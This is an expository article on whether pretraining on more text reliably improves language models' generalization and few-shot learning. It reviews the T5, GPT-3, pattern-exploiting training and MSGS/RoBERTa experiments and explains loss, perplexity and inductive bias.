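# Whether pretraining on more text reliably improves generalization and few-shot learning

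## The question and the terms it uses

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The developer gathers a very large body of text, called the corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the network until it predicts pieces of that text well from the pieces around them. Nobody has to label the text, because the pieces to be predicted are already in it. Raw text is also plentiful. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, produces about 20 terabytes of text a month.

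Does pretraining on more text keep producing better models? Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, a group based at New York University, gave an early answer in *Learning Which Features Matter* (October 2020). They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on different amounts of text and examined which rules each version preferred. They concluded that "we can probably continue to pretrain on increasingly massive training sets" to improve the generalization and few-shot learning of models like Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3. Their models had picked up useful features of language early but learned to rely on them only much later, so they hoped better methods might speed up learning by "reducing the amount of data needed to learn which features matter". They added that ever more pretraining might not be "the only or best way" to achieve these improvements.

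The two halves are compatible, since more text can keep helping even if a better method gets the same benefit from less. But they call for different experiments. A researcher can test the first by adding text and checking whether performance improves, and the second by fixing a level of performance and finding how little text is needed to reach it.

### From pretraining to a finished model

Language models read text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word splits into several, so a corpus holds somewhat more tokens than words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. During pretraining, RoBERTa and T5 learned to fill in missing tokens, while GPT-3 learned to predict the next one.

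Predicting text well takes many kinds of knowledge. Raffel and colleagues describe a range from the spelling and meaning of words to facts such as that a tuba will not fit in most backpacks. A model that has learned some of this knowledge needs less help with later tasks.

Researchers call a model at the end of pretraining a base model, and they call everything done to it later post-training. The oldest kind of post-training is fine-tuning, in which the developer further adjusts the parameters using examples of one particular task, such as sentences labeled as praise or complaint. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. Another kind is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is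 (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining roughly as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it. A finished product's test score reflects both stages, so a better score on a newer product does not by itself show that its pretraining was better.

Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting a new set of labeled examples for every task, so they put a few solved examples into the prompt, the text a user gives the model. A translation prompt might hold several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence to translate. The model answers by continuing the text, and its parameters do not change. Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and testing a model this way is called few-shot evaluation. Brown and colleagues usually gave between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit into the 2,048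 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. A test with one example is one-shot, and a test with only an instruction is zero-shot.

A high few-shot score does not always mean that a model learned much from the examples, because it may already have known the task. Comparing that score with the zero-shot score helps to separate the two cases. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with an instruction alone and 41.5% in the few-shot test, so the examples helped considerably. It is hard to tell whether they taught the model something new or only helped it recognize a kind of exercise it had met during pretraining. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave that question open.

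Generalization means performing well on cases that differ, slightly or greatly, from those in the training data. A model fine-tuned on film reviews may do well on new film reviews but badly on reviews of kettles, and researchers who worry about generalization are usually concerned with the second case. Brown and colleagues noted evidence that fine-tuned models can fit their training examples too closely and do poorly on data unlike them. They also cited an earlier finding that larger models do not necessarily do better on such data.

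### Loss, the measure of prediction

Training needs a number to push down, and for language models that number is the loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

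If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and the loss is their mean, 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is e^1.386, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both numbers, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Giving an actual token a very low probability raises the loss sharply, since a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum that is averaged.

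Engineers also speak of compression, because better prediction means a shorter file. In base 2, the same three terms come to 1, 2 and 3 bits, which is about the space an ideal code built on the model's predictions would need to store those tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses this equivalence to argue that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

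Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which is kept out of the training corpus, because a model can do well on training text by memorizing it. When comparing losses, they also have to account for how each model splits text into tokens. If a second model split the three-token text above into six tokens and gave the whole text the same total probability, its loss would be 0.693 and its perplexity 2, though it predicted the text no better. This effect makes raw perplexities from different model families hard to compare, and Taylor and McCoy propose a correction for it in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

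Loss also measures only the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Inductive bias

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. An inductive bias is a learner's preference among the rules that fit, and it determines how the learner handles cases the examples don't cover. For example, in one training set that Warstadt and colleagues built, the task is to sort sentences into two classes, 1 and 0. In the training examples, every sentence in class 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and no sentence in class 0 has either feature.

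| Sentence | Class in training | Class by the verb rule | Class by the "the" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | not in training | 1 | 0 |
| These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | not in training | 0 | 1 |

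A model can get every training sentence right either by finding the main verb or by looking for one short word. The sentences are deliberately clumsy. The second also has an "-ing" verb, but in a subordinate clause, so a model cannot succeed just by spotting the ending. Only the model's answers on the last two rows, which it gets after training, show which rule it learned.

Pretraining can change the outcome because fine-tuning starts from the parameter values that pretraining produced and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts the labels correctly. Both rules fit the labels, so the model tends to end up with whichever rule is easier to reach from its starting parameters. Unlike a network with random parameters, a pretrained one may already represent main verbs, and with enough pretraining it may also give that information more weight than the presence of a particular word.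 Warstadt and colleagues treat these as separate achievements and base their forecast on the long delay they saw between them.

Which bias is useful depends on the task. A model that looks for verbs would be little help to someone who wanted to find sentences containing "the". For most uses of language, though, people want a rule based on grammar or meaning, and the 2020 work calls a bias helpful when it favors that kind of rule.

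A network's bias comes from its design as well as its training text, which gives some support to the hope for smaller corpora. Warstadt and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues, also from 2020, in which building grammatical structure into a network improved its judgments of grammar more than increasing the training text from 1 million to 40 million words did.

### Three meanings of "more pretraining"

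"More pretraining" can mean training on more distinct text, processing more tokens (counting repeats), or training a larger model. Reading a corpus of 1 billion tokens ten times and reading a corpus of 10 billion tokens once both process 10 billion tokens. At the same model size, they take about the same compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but the larger corpus gives the model ten times as much distinct text to learn from.

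GPT-3's training run covered Wikipedia (about 3 billion tokens) 3.4 times but less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text, so the size of its corpus was quite different from the number of tokens processed in training.

Developers often change several of these things together. Raffel and colleagues observe that one can often get better performance "simply by training a larger model on a larger data set", which is useful advice for building a model but doesn't explain why performance improved. If a laboratory trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, then one of 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the second does better, the gain could come from the larger model, the extra text, or both together, if the small model lacked the capacity to benefit from the extra text. Separating these effects takes two further runs, the small model on the large corpus and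 the large model on the small one. At the largest scales such runs are expensive, and laboratories have reason to spend the money on the model they expect to be best.

The work behind the 2020 forecast has a mild form of this problem. Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller models for their smaller corpora to prevent memorization, so the versions of RoBERTa they compared can differ in model size as well as in the amount of training text.

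### Four claims about improvement

"Improve" is as vague as "more". The statement that pretraining reliably improves models can mean at least four things, and a researcher can confirm one and find another false.

The most modest meaning of "improves generalization" is that average loss on held-out text falls. Testing this takes a series of base models and one fixed held-out text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran this test on 13 of its own base models, using a held-out set drawn from the company's code. A fall in loss on code does not imply an equal fall on novels or legal contracts.

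A stronger claim is that average scores rise on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Brown and colleagues considered whether a lower loss might reflect only the quirks of a particular corpus, and reported that in their experiments it came with consistent gains across many language tasks. But scores can also rise while loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models whose parameters are public and estimated that, at a fixed base-model perplexity, their scores on a broad capabilities index grew about half as fast as those of the best such models. A larger corpus of web text is also more likely to contain the test questions, and a model can then score well because it has already read the answers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug in their filter left some in.

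The claim that every ability improves is much stronger, and one well-documented decline would refute it. An average can easily hide such a decline. Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and longer pretraining raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 3, which cuts the typical probability of the right token from about 37% to 5%. This adds only 0.002 to the average loss. If the loss on all other tokens falls by 0.01 in the same run, the average still improves, even though the model has become much worse at arithmetic.

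The last claim is that a model's biases become more useful, so that it more often picks the rule people intended when the examples allow several. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this because, if the test questions share an accidental pattern with the training examples, a model that relies on the pattern scores as well as one that has grasped the task. Brown and colleagues warned that fine-tuned models' scores may exaggerate their ability for this reason. Detecting the difference requires test cases where the rules give different answers, like the last two rows of the table. Warstadt and colleagues gathered this kind of evidence for simple grammatical rules in fine-tuned models. They extended their forecast to few-shot learning in models like GPT-3, which they had not tested.

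## 2019 to 2020: what the T5 and GPT-3 experiments varied

When Warstadt and colleagues made their forecast about models like T5 and GPT-3, the developers of both had already published large sets of experiments. At Google, Raffel and colleagues first released their work on T5 in late 2019. They varied the corpus, the amount of training and the size of the model, mostly one at a time, and tested the results after fine-tuning. At OpenAI, Brown and colleagues released GPT-3 in May 2020. They varied the size of the model but not the text, and tested mainly with examples in the prompt. The T5 experiments therefore give evidence about the effect of more text after fine-tuning, but neither set of experiments shows how more text affects few-shot learning.

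### How T5 worked

Comparing many ways of training is hard when each task needs its own kind of output, such as a label or a sentence, so Raffel and colleagues turned every task into a text-to-text problem, in which the model reads text and writes text. The input starts with a few words that name the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model learns to write "Das ist gut." To judge whether one sentence follows from another, it writes a single word, such as "entailment". This let them use one network, one loss and one training procedure throughout.

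In the gap-filling task used for the final T5 models, the researchers removed 15% of the tokens in each passage, in runs averaging three tokens, replaced each run with a marker, and trained the model to write the missing tokens.

The text came from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl. Most of it was not ordinary prose, and much of it was menus, error messages and duplicates. The team kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, any word from a list of obscenities, or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. It also deleted all but one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage and used a language detector to remove pages that were probably not in English. About 750 GB remained, which the team named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

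The final T5 models ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and each processed about 1 trillion tokens. This implies that each model went through C4 about five times, although Raffel and colleagues considered the corpus big enough for long training without repeats. By their figures, their smallest corpus, a 16 GB copy of Wikipedia, holds about 4.25 billion tokens, or just under 4 bytes per token. At that rate, C4 holds roughly 200 billion tokens.

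The T5 team fine-tuned its models on labeled examples of each task before scoring them, so none of the scores measure learning from a few examples in a prompt. For the final models, the team also mixed labeled examples from the tasks into the raw text used for pretraining. The benchmarks included GLUE and SuperGLUE, which each average a set of language-understanding tests (SuperGLUE's are harder), and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Scores on all three run from 0 to 100.

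### Changing the text that T5 read

For most experiments, Raffel and colleagues used a baseline model with 220 million parameters, which processed 34 billion tokens of C4 without repeating any. To test whether it needed that much distinct text, they pretrained it on much smaller subsets of C4, repeating each one until the model had again processed 34 billion tokens.

| Distinct tokens | Times read | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
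|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 1 | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.87 | 80.97 | 72.03 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.62 | 79.78 | 69.97 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.55 | 76.27 | 64.76 |
| 8.4 million | 4,096 | 76.34 | 70.92 | 59.29 |

With a sixty-fourth of the distinct text, or about half a billion tokens, the model did about as well as with the full corpus. With 134 million tokens it lost about a point, and with 8.4 million it lost 12 points on SuperGLUE. The loss on the training text fell as the corpus shrank, and Raffel and colleagues suspected that the model was memorizing its text. They still recommended large corpora, because raw text was cheap and a larger model might memorize more readily. This is the only T5 or GPT-3 experiment that changed the amount of distinct text and held everything else fixed. It suggests that half a billion tokens was nearly enough for a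 model of this size with this amount of training. Researchers studied the harm from repeating text in more detail after 2022.

Translation hardly suffered, even with 4,096 repeats of the pretraining text. The English-to-German score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 26.98 to 26.37. C4 is an English corpus, and the model learned to write German during fine-tuning.

The quality of the text mattered more than the size of the collection it came from. A version of C4 without most of the filters held 6.1 TB, about eight times as much as the filtered version, but the baseline model scored lower on every task after training on it. Its SuperGLUE score fell from 71.36 to 68.04. The model processed 34 billion tokens in both runs, a small part of either collection, so the larger one lowered the average quality of the text it trained on without increasing the amount.

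Pretraining on a smaller corpus sometimes gave better results than pretraining on C4. Wikipedia combined with a collection of e-books, 20 GB in total and less than 3% of C4's size, raised the SuperGLUE score to 73.24. Nearly all of that gain came from MultiRC, a reading test that draws more on fiction than on any other source, where the share of questions the model got entirely right rose from 25.78% to 50.93%. Pretraining on 35 GB of news text raised the score on ReCoRD, a reading test based on news articles, from 68.16 to 73.72. Wikipedia alone raised the SQuAD score slightly but lowered the SuperGLUE score by more than three points.

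These results make it hard to say how much text a model needs to generalize, because the benefit depended on how closely the corpus resembled the test. Good text of a particular kind is also scarce. When the team kept only pages that Reddit users had endorsed, they got about 2 GB from one month of Common Crawl and 17 GB from 12 months. Pretraining on the 17 GB corpus gave slightly better GLUE scores than pretraining on C4, but Raffel and colleagues did not use it for the final models, because training each one on 1 trillion tokens would have meant repeating the corpus hundreds of times.

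### Longer training against a larger T5

The team also compared ways of using four times as much compute. Training the baseline model for four times as many steps raised its SuperGLUE score from 71.36 to 74.72. A model twice the size, trained for twice as long, reached 77.18, and a model four times the size, trained for the original number of steps, reached 78.04. Even the longest run did not get through C4 once, so the extra steps gave the model new text. Still, quadrupling the model's size helped more than quadrupling the steps, on GLUE and SQuAD as well as SuperGLUE. On GLUE and SQuAD, doubling both size and steps did slightly better than either.

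Raffel and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning steps together with the pretraining steps, so the 3.4-point gain from four times the training combines the effects of both. A later run lengthened only pretraining, from 34 billion tokens to about 1 trillion. The same 220-million-parameter model's score rose from 71.36 to 73.90 on SuperGLUE and from 80.88 to 83.01 on SQuAD. The 2.5-point gain on SuperGLUE, from thirty times as many tokens, was smaller than both the earlier 3.4-point gain and the 3.3-point difference between filtered and unfiltered text.

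Other changes to the recipe helped about as much, at the same model size and token budget. These included training the model to fill in short missing runs of text, adding labeled tasks to pretraining, and using a better search for the best output. Together they raised SuperGLUE to 75.64 and SQuAD to 85.44, a larger gain on SQuAD than the thirtyfold increase in tokens produced.

Size made the largest difference. Across the five final models, which all processed about 1 trillion tokens, the SuperGLUE average climbed steadily:

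| Parameters | 60 million | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 63.3 | 76.2 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 88.9 |

The human score on the same test is 89.8, and the best earlier system scored 84.6. Translation was again an exception. English-to-Romanian scores barely changed from 220 million parameters upward (28.0, 28.1, 28.2 and 28.1), while the best earlier system scored 38.5. Raffel and colleagues concluded that scale and English-only pretraining might not be enough to match methods designed for translation.

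The T5 researchers also wanted good results after fine-tuning without first training on 1 trillion tokens. They thought filling gaps in text was probably an inefficient way to teach a model general knowledge.

### GPT-3: eight sizes and one token budget

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a 1,400-fold difference. They trained each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources, so the experiment varied model size but not the amount or mix of text.

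GPT-3's training mixture held about 500 billion tokens, 410 billion of them from filtered Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues oversampled the sources they trusted more, accepting a small amount of overfitting in return for better text. WebText2, a collection of web pages that people had linked to, made up less than 4% of the corpus but 22% of the text sampled in training. The team also trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual, following early scaling laws (formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute). Their model of about 3 billion parameters took roughly the same compute as the largest RoBERTa, which had 355 million.

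For the few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues drew examples at random from each task's training set. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. The zero-shot test gives the model only an instruction, which makes it the most convenient test but sometimes the least fair. They point out that even a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-meter dash might not know what format to use. One example often makes the format clear, and the one-shot test resembles how people explain many tasks to one another.

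On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the effect of examples in the prompt depended strongly on model size. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% in the few-shot test. The few-shot prompt presented the examples as fill-in-the-blank sentences, from which the model could infer that the answer had to be a single closing word. The same format reduced the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. Across the 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

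### Strong and weak few-shot results

With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE. BERT-Large, an older Google model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3's scores varied widely by task. It scored 92.0% on COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, and 49.4% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50% on WiC, and none of the prompt wordings the team tried worked well.

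*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) lists all eight models' scores on SuperGLUE's development questions, so GPT-3's average differs a little from its test score. The table shows the average and three of the tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and RTE asks whether one sentence implies another.

| Parameters | Average | BoolQ | RTE | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
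| 125 million | 50.1 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 49.8 |
| 350 million | 56.2 | 60.6 | 48.4 | 55.0 |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 62.0 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 51.1 |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 55.3 |

GPT-3 did well on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Its few-shot F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlapping words) was 85.0, compared with 90.7 for the best fine-tuned system. It scored 81.5 without any examples, so the instruction alone brought out most of the ability it showed. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 71.2% right in the few-shot test and 64.3% with no examples. T5's largest model got 50.1% after fine-tuning. Neither model could look anything up.

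GPT-3 did badly on other reading tests. On DROP, which mixes reading with counting and arithmetic, it scored 36.5 against 89.1 for the best fine-tuned system. On English exam questions for high-school students, it got 46.8% right against 90.0%, and the examples in the prompt had added only about a point. Tests that require comparing two sentences were a common weakness. On ANLI, which uses deliberately tricky questions about whether one sentence implies another, the seven smaller models stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system, but only in the third of the benchmark's three rounds. Brown and colleagues suspected that the left-to-right design was partly to blame, because the model cannot reread the first sentence after seeing the second.

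Arithmetic gave the sharpest contrast between model sizes. The researchers tested ten kinds of problem, with 2,000 examples of each, and counted only exactly correct answers. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition, but only 25 to 26% on four-digit addition and subtraction and 9 to 10% with five digits. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and every other kind less than 10% of the time. To check for memorized answers, the researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also included failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting to calculate.

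### Test questions in the corpus

The faulty filter had left some text in GPT-3's corpus that overlapped with the benchmarks, so Brown and colleagues tried to measure how much this affected the scores. They made a clean copy of each benchmark by dropping every item that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text. If memorized answers had inflated a score, GPT-3 should do worse on the clean copy.

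For a quarter of the benchmarks, the procedure flagged more than half the items, yet most scores hardly changed. On three reading tests it flagged over 90%, but in every case the team inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions or answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score on unflagged items was 3 points lower. A model one twenty-fifth the size showed a similar drop despite having much less capacity to memorize, so the team suspected that the flagged items were easier. It could not prove this and marked the score with an asterisk. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, 132 of the items appeared in the training text in some form, and the score on unflagged items was 2.6% lower. The team dropped several word-prediction tests because nearly all of their text was in the corpus.

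The check could miss some inflation if the clean items happen to be easier than the rest. But that would have to happen on many benchmarks, each time by nearly the amount needed to hide the inflation, so memorized answers probably do not explain GPT-3's results in general.

### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

GPT-3's scores persuaded some observers that much larger models would keep improving. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that Gwern Branwen later revised, described a strong and a weak version of this idea. In the strong version, researchers need to find a network design that scales well and then train ever larger versions of it. Sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of a mind, but can then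 scale up each part.

The argument for the strong version starts from prediction. A program with no information about the language needs 8 bits to predict each character of a text. If it learns how often each letter occurs, it needs about 5, and if it learns which words exist, 3 or 4. Learning associations between words and some grammar reduces this to about 2, while a person needs about 0.7. Even a small later gain can reflect an important improvement. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, although any reader would notice the error. Branwen concluded that most of the remaining gap between models and people is reasoning and knowledge of the world, and that a model can only close it by acquiring them.

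Branwen also gave a reason the amount and variety of text should matter. A network learns shortcuts first, because they are simple. It can memorize thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add. But if the text contains far more sums than the network can memorize, a general method of addition will eventually predict better than a memorized list. Branwen cited Warstadt and colleagues as evidence that networks move from surface patterns toward more human linguistic preferences as their training data grows.

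GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic rose steeply between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but both models were trained on the same mixture of text for the same number of tokens. The corpus evidently contained enough text for a model to learn three-digit addition, but the smaller models failed to learn it. The GPT-3 runs cannot show whether a large model would also fail if trained on less text, because the team never tried this.

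In the essay, Branwen also gives reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. A model might spend all its capacity on surface patterns and literal facts, or its design might prevent it from representing abstractions at any size. Before GPT-3, Branwen had expected the gains from scaling to fade by about 100 billion parameters.

Skeptics discussing the GPT-3 paper online in 2020 looked at individual tasks rather than averages. On WiC and several reading tests, the curves seemed to flatten well below the scores of fine-tuned systems, and on other tasks the results varied so much that nobody could tell whether size helped. The skeptics also expected fine-tuning to remain the better way to use what a model had learned. Defenders of the paper answered that some abilities had appeared suddenly at the largest size, so a flat curve might not stay flat. The SuperGLUE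 table contains some evidence for each side. WiC scores barely change over a 1,400-fold increase in size. RTE scores rise by 12 points at the last step, but they had dropped by 7 between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so part of that rise could be noise. Three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% on 2,000 problems, which noise cannot explain.

### Few-shot results from much smaller models

Schick and Schütze challenged the idea that few-shot learning needs an enormous model. They worked with ALBERT, a Google model with 223 million parameters, which makes GPT-3 785 times as large. Their method, pattern-exploiting training, turns a task into a sentence with a gap. To classify a restaurant review, for instance, it adds "It was" and a blank to the review and compares how likely the model finds "great" and "terrible" in the gap. The method then has several steps:

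1. Write several such sentences for the task, and for each one fine-tune three copies of the model on the 32 labeled examples.
2. Let all the copies together label a larger set of examples that have no labels, up to 20,000 per task.
3. Train one final model on those labels.

The final model scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE, and a version that repeated the labeling over several rounds scored 75.4, against GPT-3's 71.8. On WiC the two versions scored 50.7 and 49.3, no better than GPT-3.

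Both approaches are called few-shot, but they measure different things. ALBERT's parameters changed during the test, while GPT-3's did not, and ALBERT also used unlabeled examples. The unlabeled examples mattered little for accuracy. On three of the tasks, the group of fine-tuned copies averaged 68.0 without the last two steps, which used those examples, and 66.6 with them. The choice of the 32 labeled examples mattered more. With two other random sets, the average on those tasks was 63.2 and 67.6, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. The evidence that the smaller model matched GPT-3 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat GPT-3.

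What a model learned in pretraining still made a large difference. When Schick and Schütze replaced ALBERT with RoBERTa and GPT-2, both somewhat larger, the average score on the three tasks fell from 71.8 to 63.7 and 52.0, respectively. These models differ in design and training text, so the comparison does not isolate which difference mattered, but it does show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to few-shot ability.

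Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, measured how far extra labeled examples can make up for a smaller model. They took four versions of T5 that had been pretrained without labeled data, ranging from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 examples of each of 12 tasks. They trained 7,680 models to average over different samples of examples and choose good settings. The table compares the version with 800 million parameters to GPT-3, which saw at most 64 examples.

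| Task | T5, 32 examples | T5, 128 | T5, 512 | T5, 2,048 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 68.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| BoolQ | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Natural Questions | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

On the first four tasks, the smaller model caught up with between 128 and 2,048 examples. That is a small number to collect, since people write SQuAD questions at about one per minute, and one person could write 480 in a working day. Extra examples did not help on the last two tasks, which ask for facts without providing a passage, and only larger models did better. When Kirstain and colleagues removed the answer choices from multiple-choice tests, the benefit of extra examples mostly disappeared too. Their explanation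 is that a model can learn a strategy, such as ruling out unlikely answers, from a few hundred examples, but must already have the facts from pretraining.

That explanation links the factual part of few-shot performance to pretraining, but it does not separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the model's capacity to store it. All four T5 models were pretrained on C4, so the larger ones recalled more from the same corpus.

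### Prompting a model from the T5 family

Researchers had long tested T5-style models after fine-tuning, but few had got them to learn from a prompt. Patel, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, showed that mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 3.7 billion parameters, could do so without any fine-tuning. Because pretraining had taught it to fill short gaps, it tended to stop after translating only the beginning of a sentence. They solved this by prompting it repeatedly, each time adding only the first word of its answer to the prompt, until the model output a signal that the translation was finished. On Russian-to-English translation with two examples, a single prompt scored 5.6 on a translation measure and repeated prompts scored 26.9. Both methods used the same pretrained model, so a low few-shot score can reflect the prompting method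 as much as what the model has learned.

Across 182 language pairs, mT5 averaged 12.3 with two examples. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model averaged 5.0 with 32 examples, and XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, averaged 12.2. XGLM is similar in design to GPT-3 but was trained on many more languages, which probably explains much of its lead over GPT-3. Patel and colleagues concede that the three models also differ in architecture and training settings, so their result does not prove that gap-filling is the better way to pretrain.

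### The missing comparison

None of these researchers tested few-shot learning by training the same model on a small corpus and then on a large one, and comparing T5 with GPT-3 does not fill the gap. Based on the mixture's figures, GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion distinct tokens, counting all of the smaller sources but only the parts of Common Crawl and the books that were used. C4 holds around 200 billion by the earlier estimate, which is close, although the two models split text into tokens differently. T5 processed more than three times as many tokens as GPT-3 in total. GPT-3's advantage on TriviaQA is therefore unlikely to come from a larger corpus or longer training, and its size or pretraining method is a likelier cause.

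The experiments on truncated versions of C4 are direct evidence of diminishing returns for fine-tuned models, but Raffel and colleagues ran them only with a 220-million-parameter model. An 11-billion-parameter model can store more facts, so it might have gained more from the extra text, or it might have memorized a small corpus sooner. Testing this would have meant training the larger model on each truncated version too, which would have taken many times more compute.

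Neither group considered it desirable to need so much text. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 was pretrained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and they called for methods that learn more from each piece of text. They thought better algorithms or experience of the physical world might help. They also warned that the training objective might reach a limit because it weights every token equally, regardless of which ones are most important to predict.

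## Late 2020: how much text RoBERTa needed to prefer linguistic rules

The T5 and GPT-3 experiments measured how often models answered correctly, but a model can answer correctly by following the wrong rule. Warstadt and colleagues tested which rule a model follows when its training examples fit two, and how that changes with more pretraining text. They built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS (pronounced "messages"), and used it to test versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. They based their forecast about T5 and GPT-3 on the results.

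### Two rules for every task

In each MSGS task, a model sorts sentences into two classes. The task combines a linguistic feature, which takes some knowledge of grammar to recognize, with a surface feature, which a short program could detect from characters and word order alone.

| Kind | Feature | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
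| Linguistic | Adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Main verb ending in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Surface | "The" as the first word | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | More than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
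| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

The control construction is the hardest of these to see. "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep" differ only in the adjective, but "eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes her sleeping.

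Pairing each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features gives 20 tasks. In every task, as in the earlier example of "-ing" verbs and the word "the", the training sentences fit both rules, and only the test sentences distinguish between them.

A program generated all the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries, so many are odd, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences. For tasks that depended on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test also used different words, so a model could not succeed by memorizing a list.

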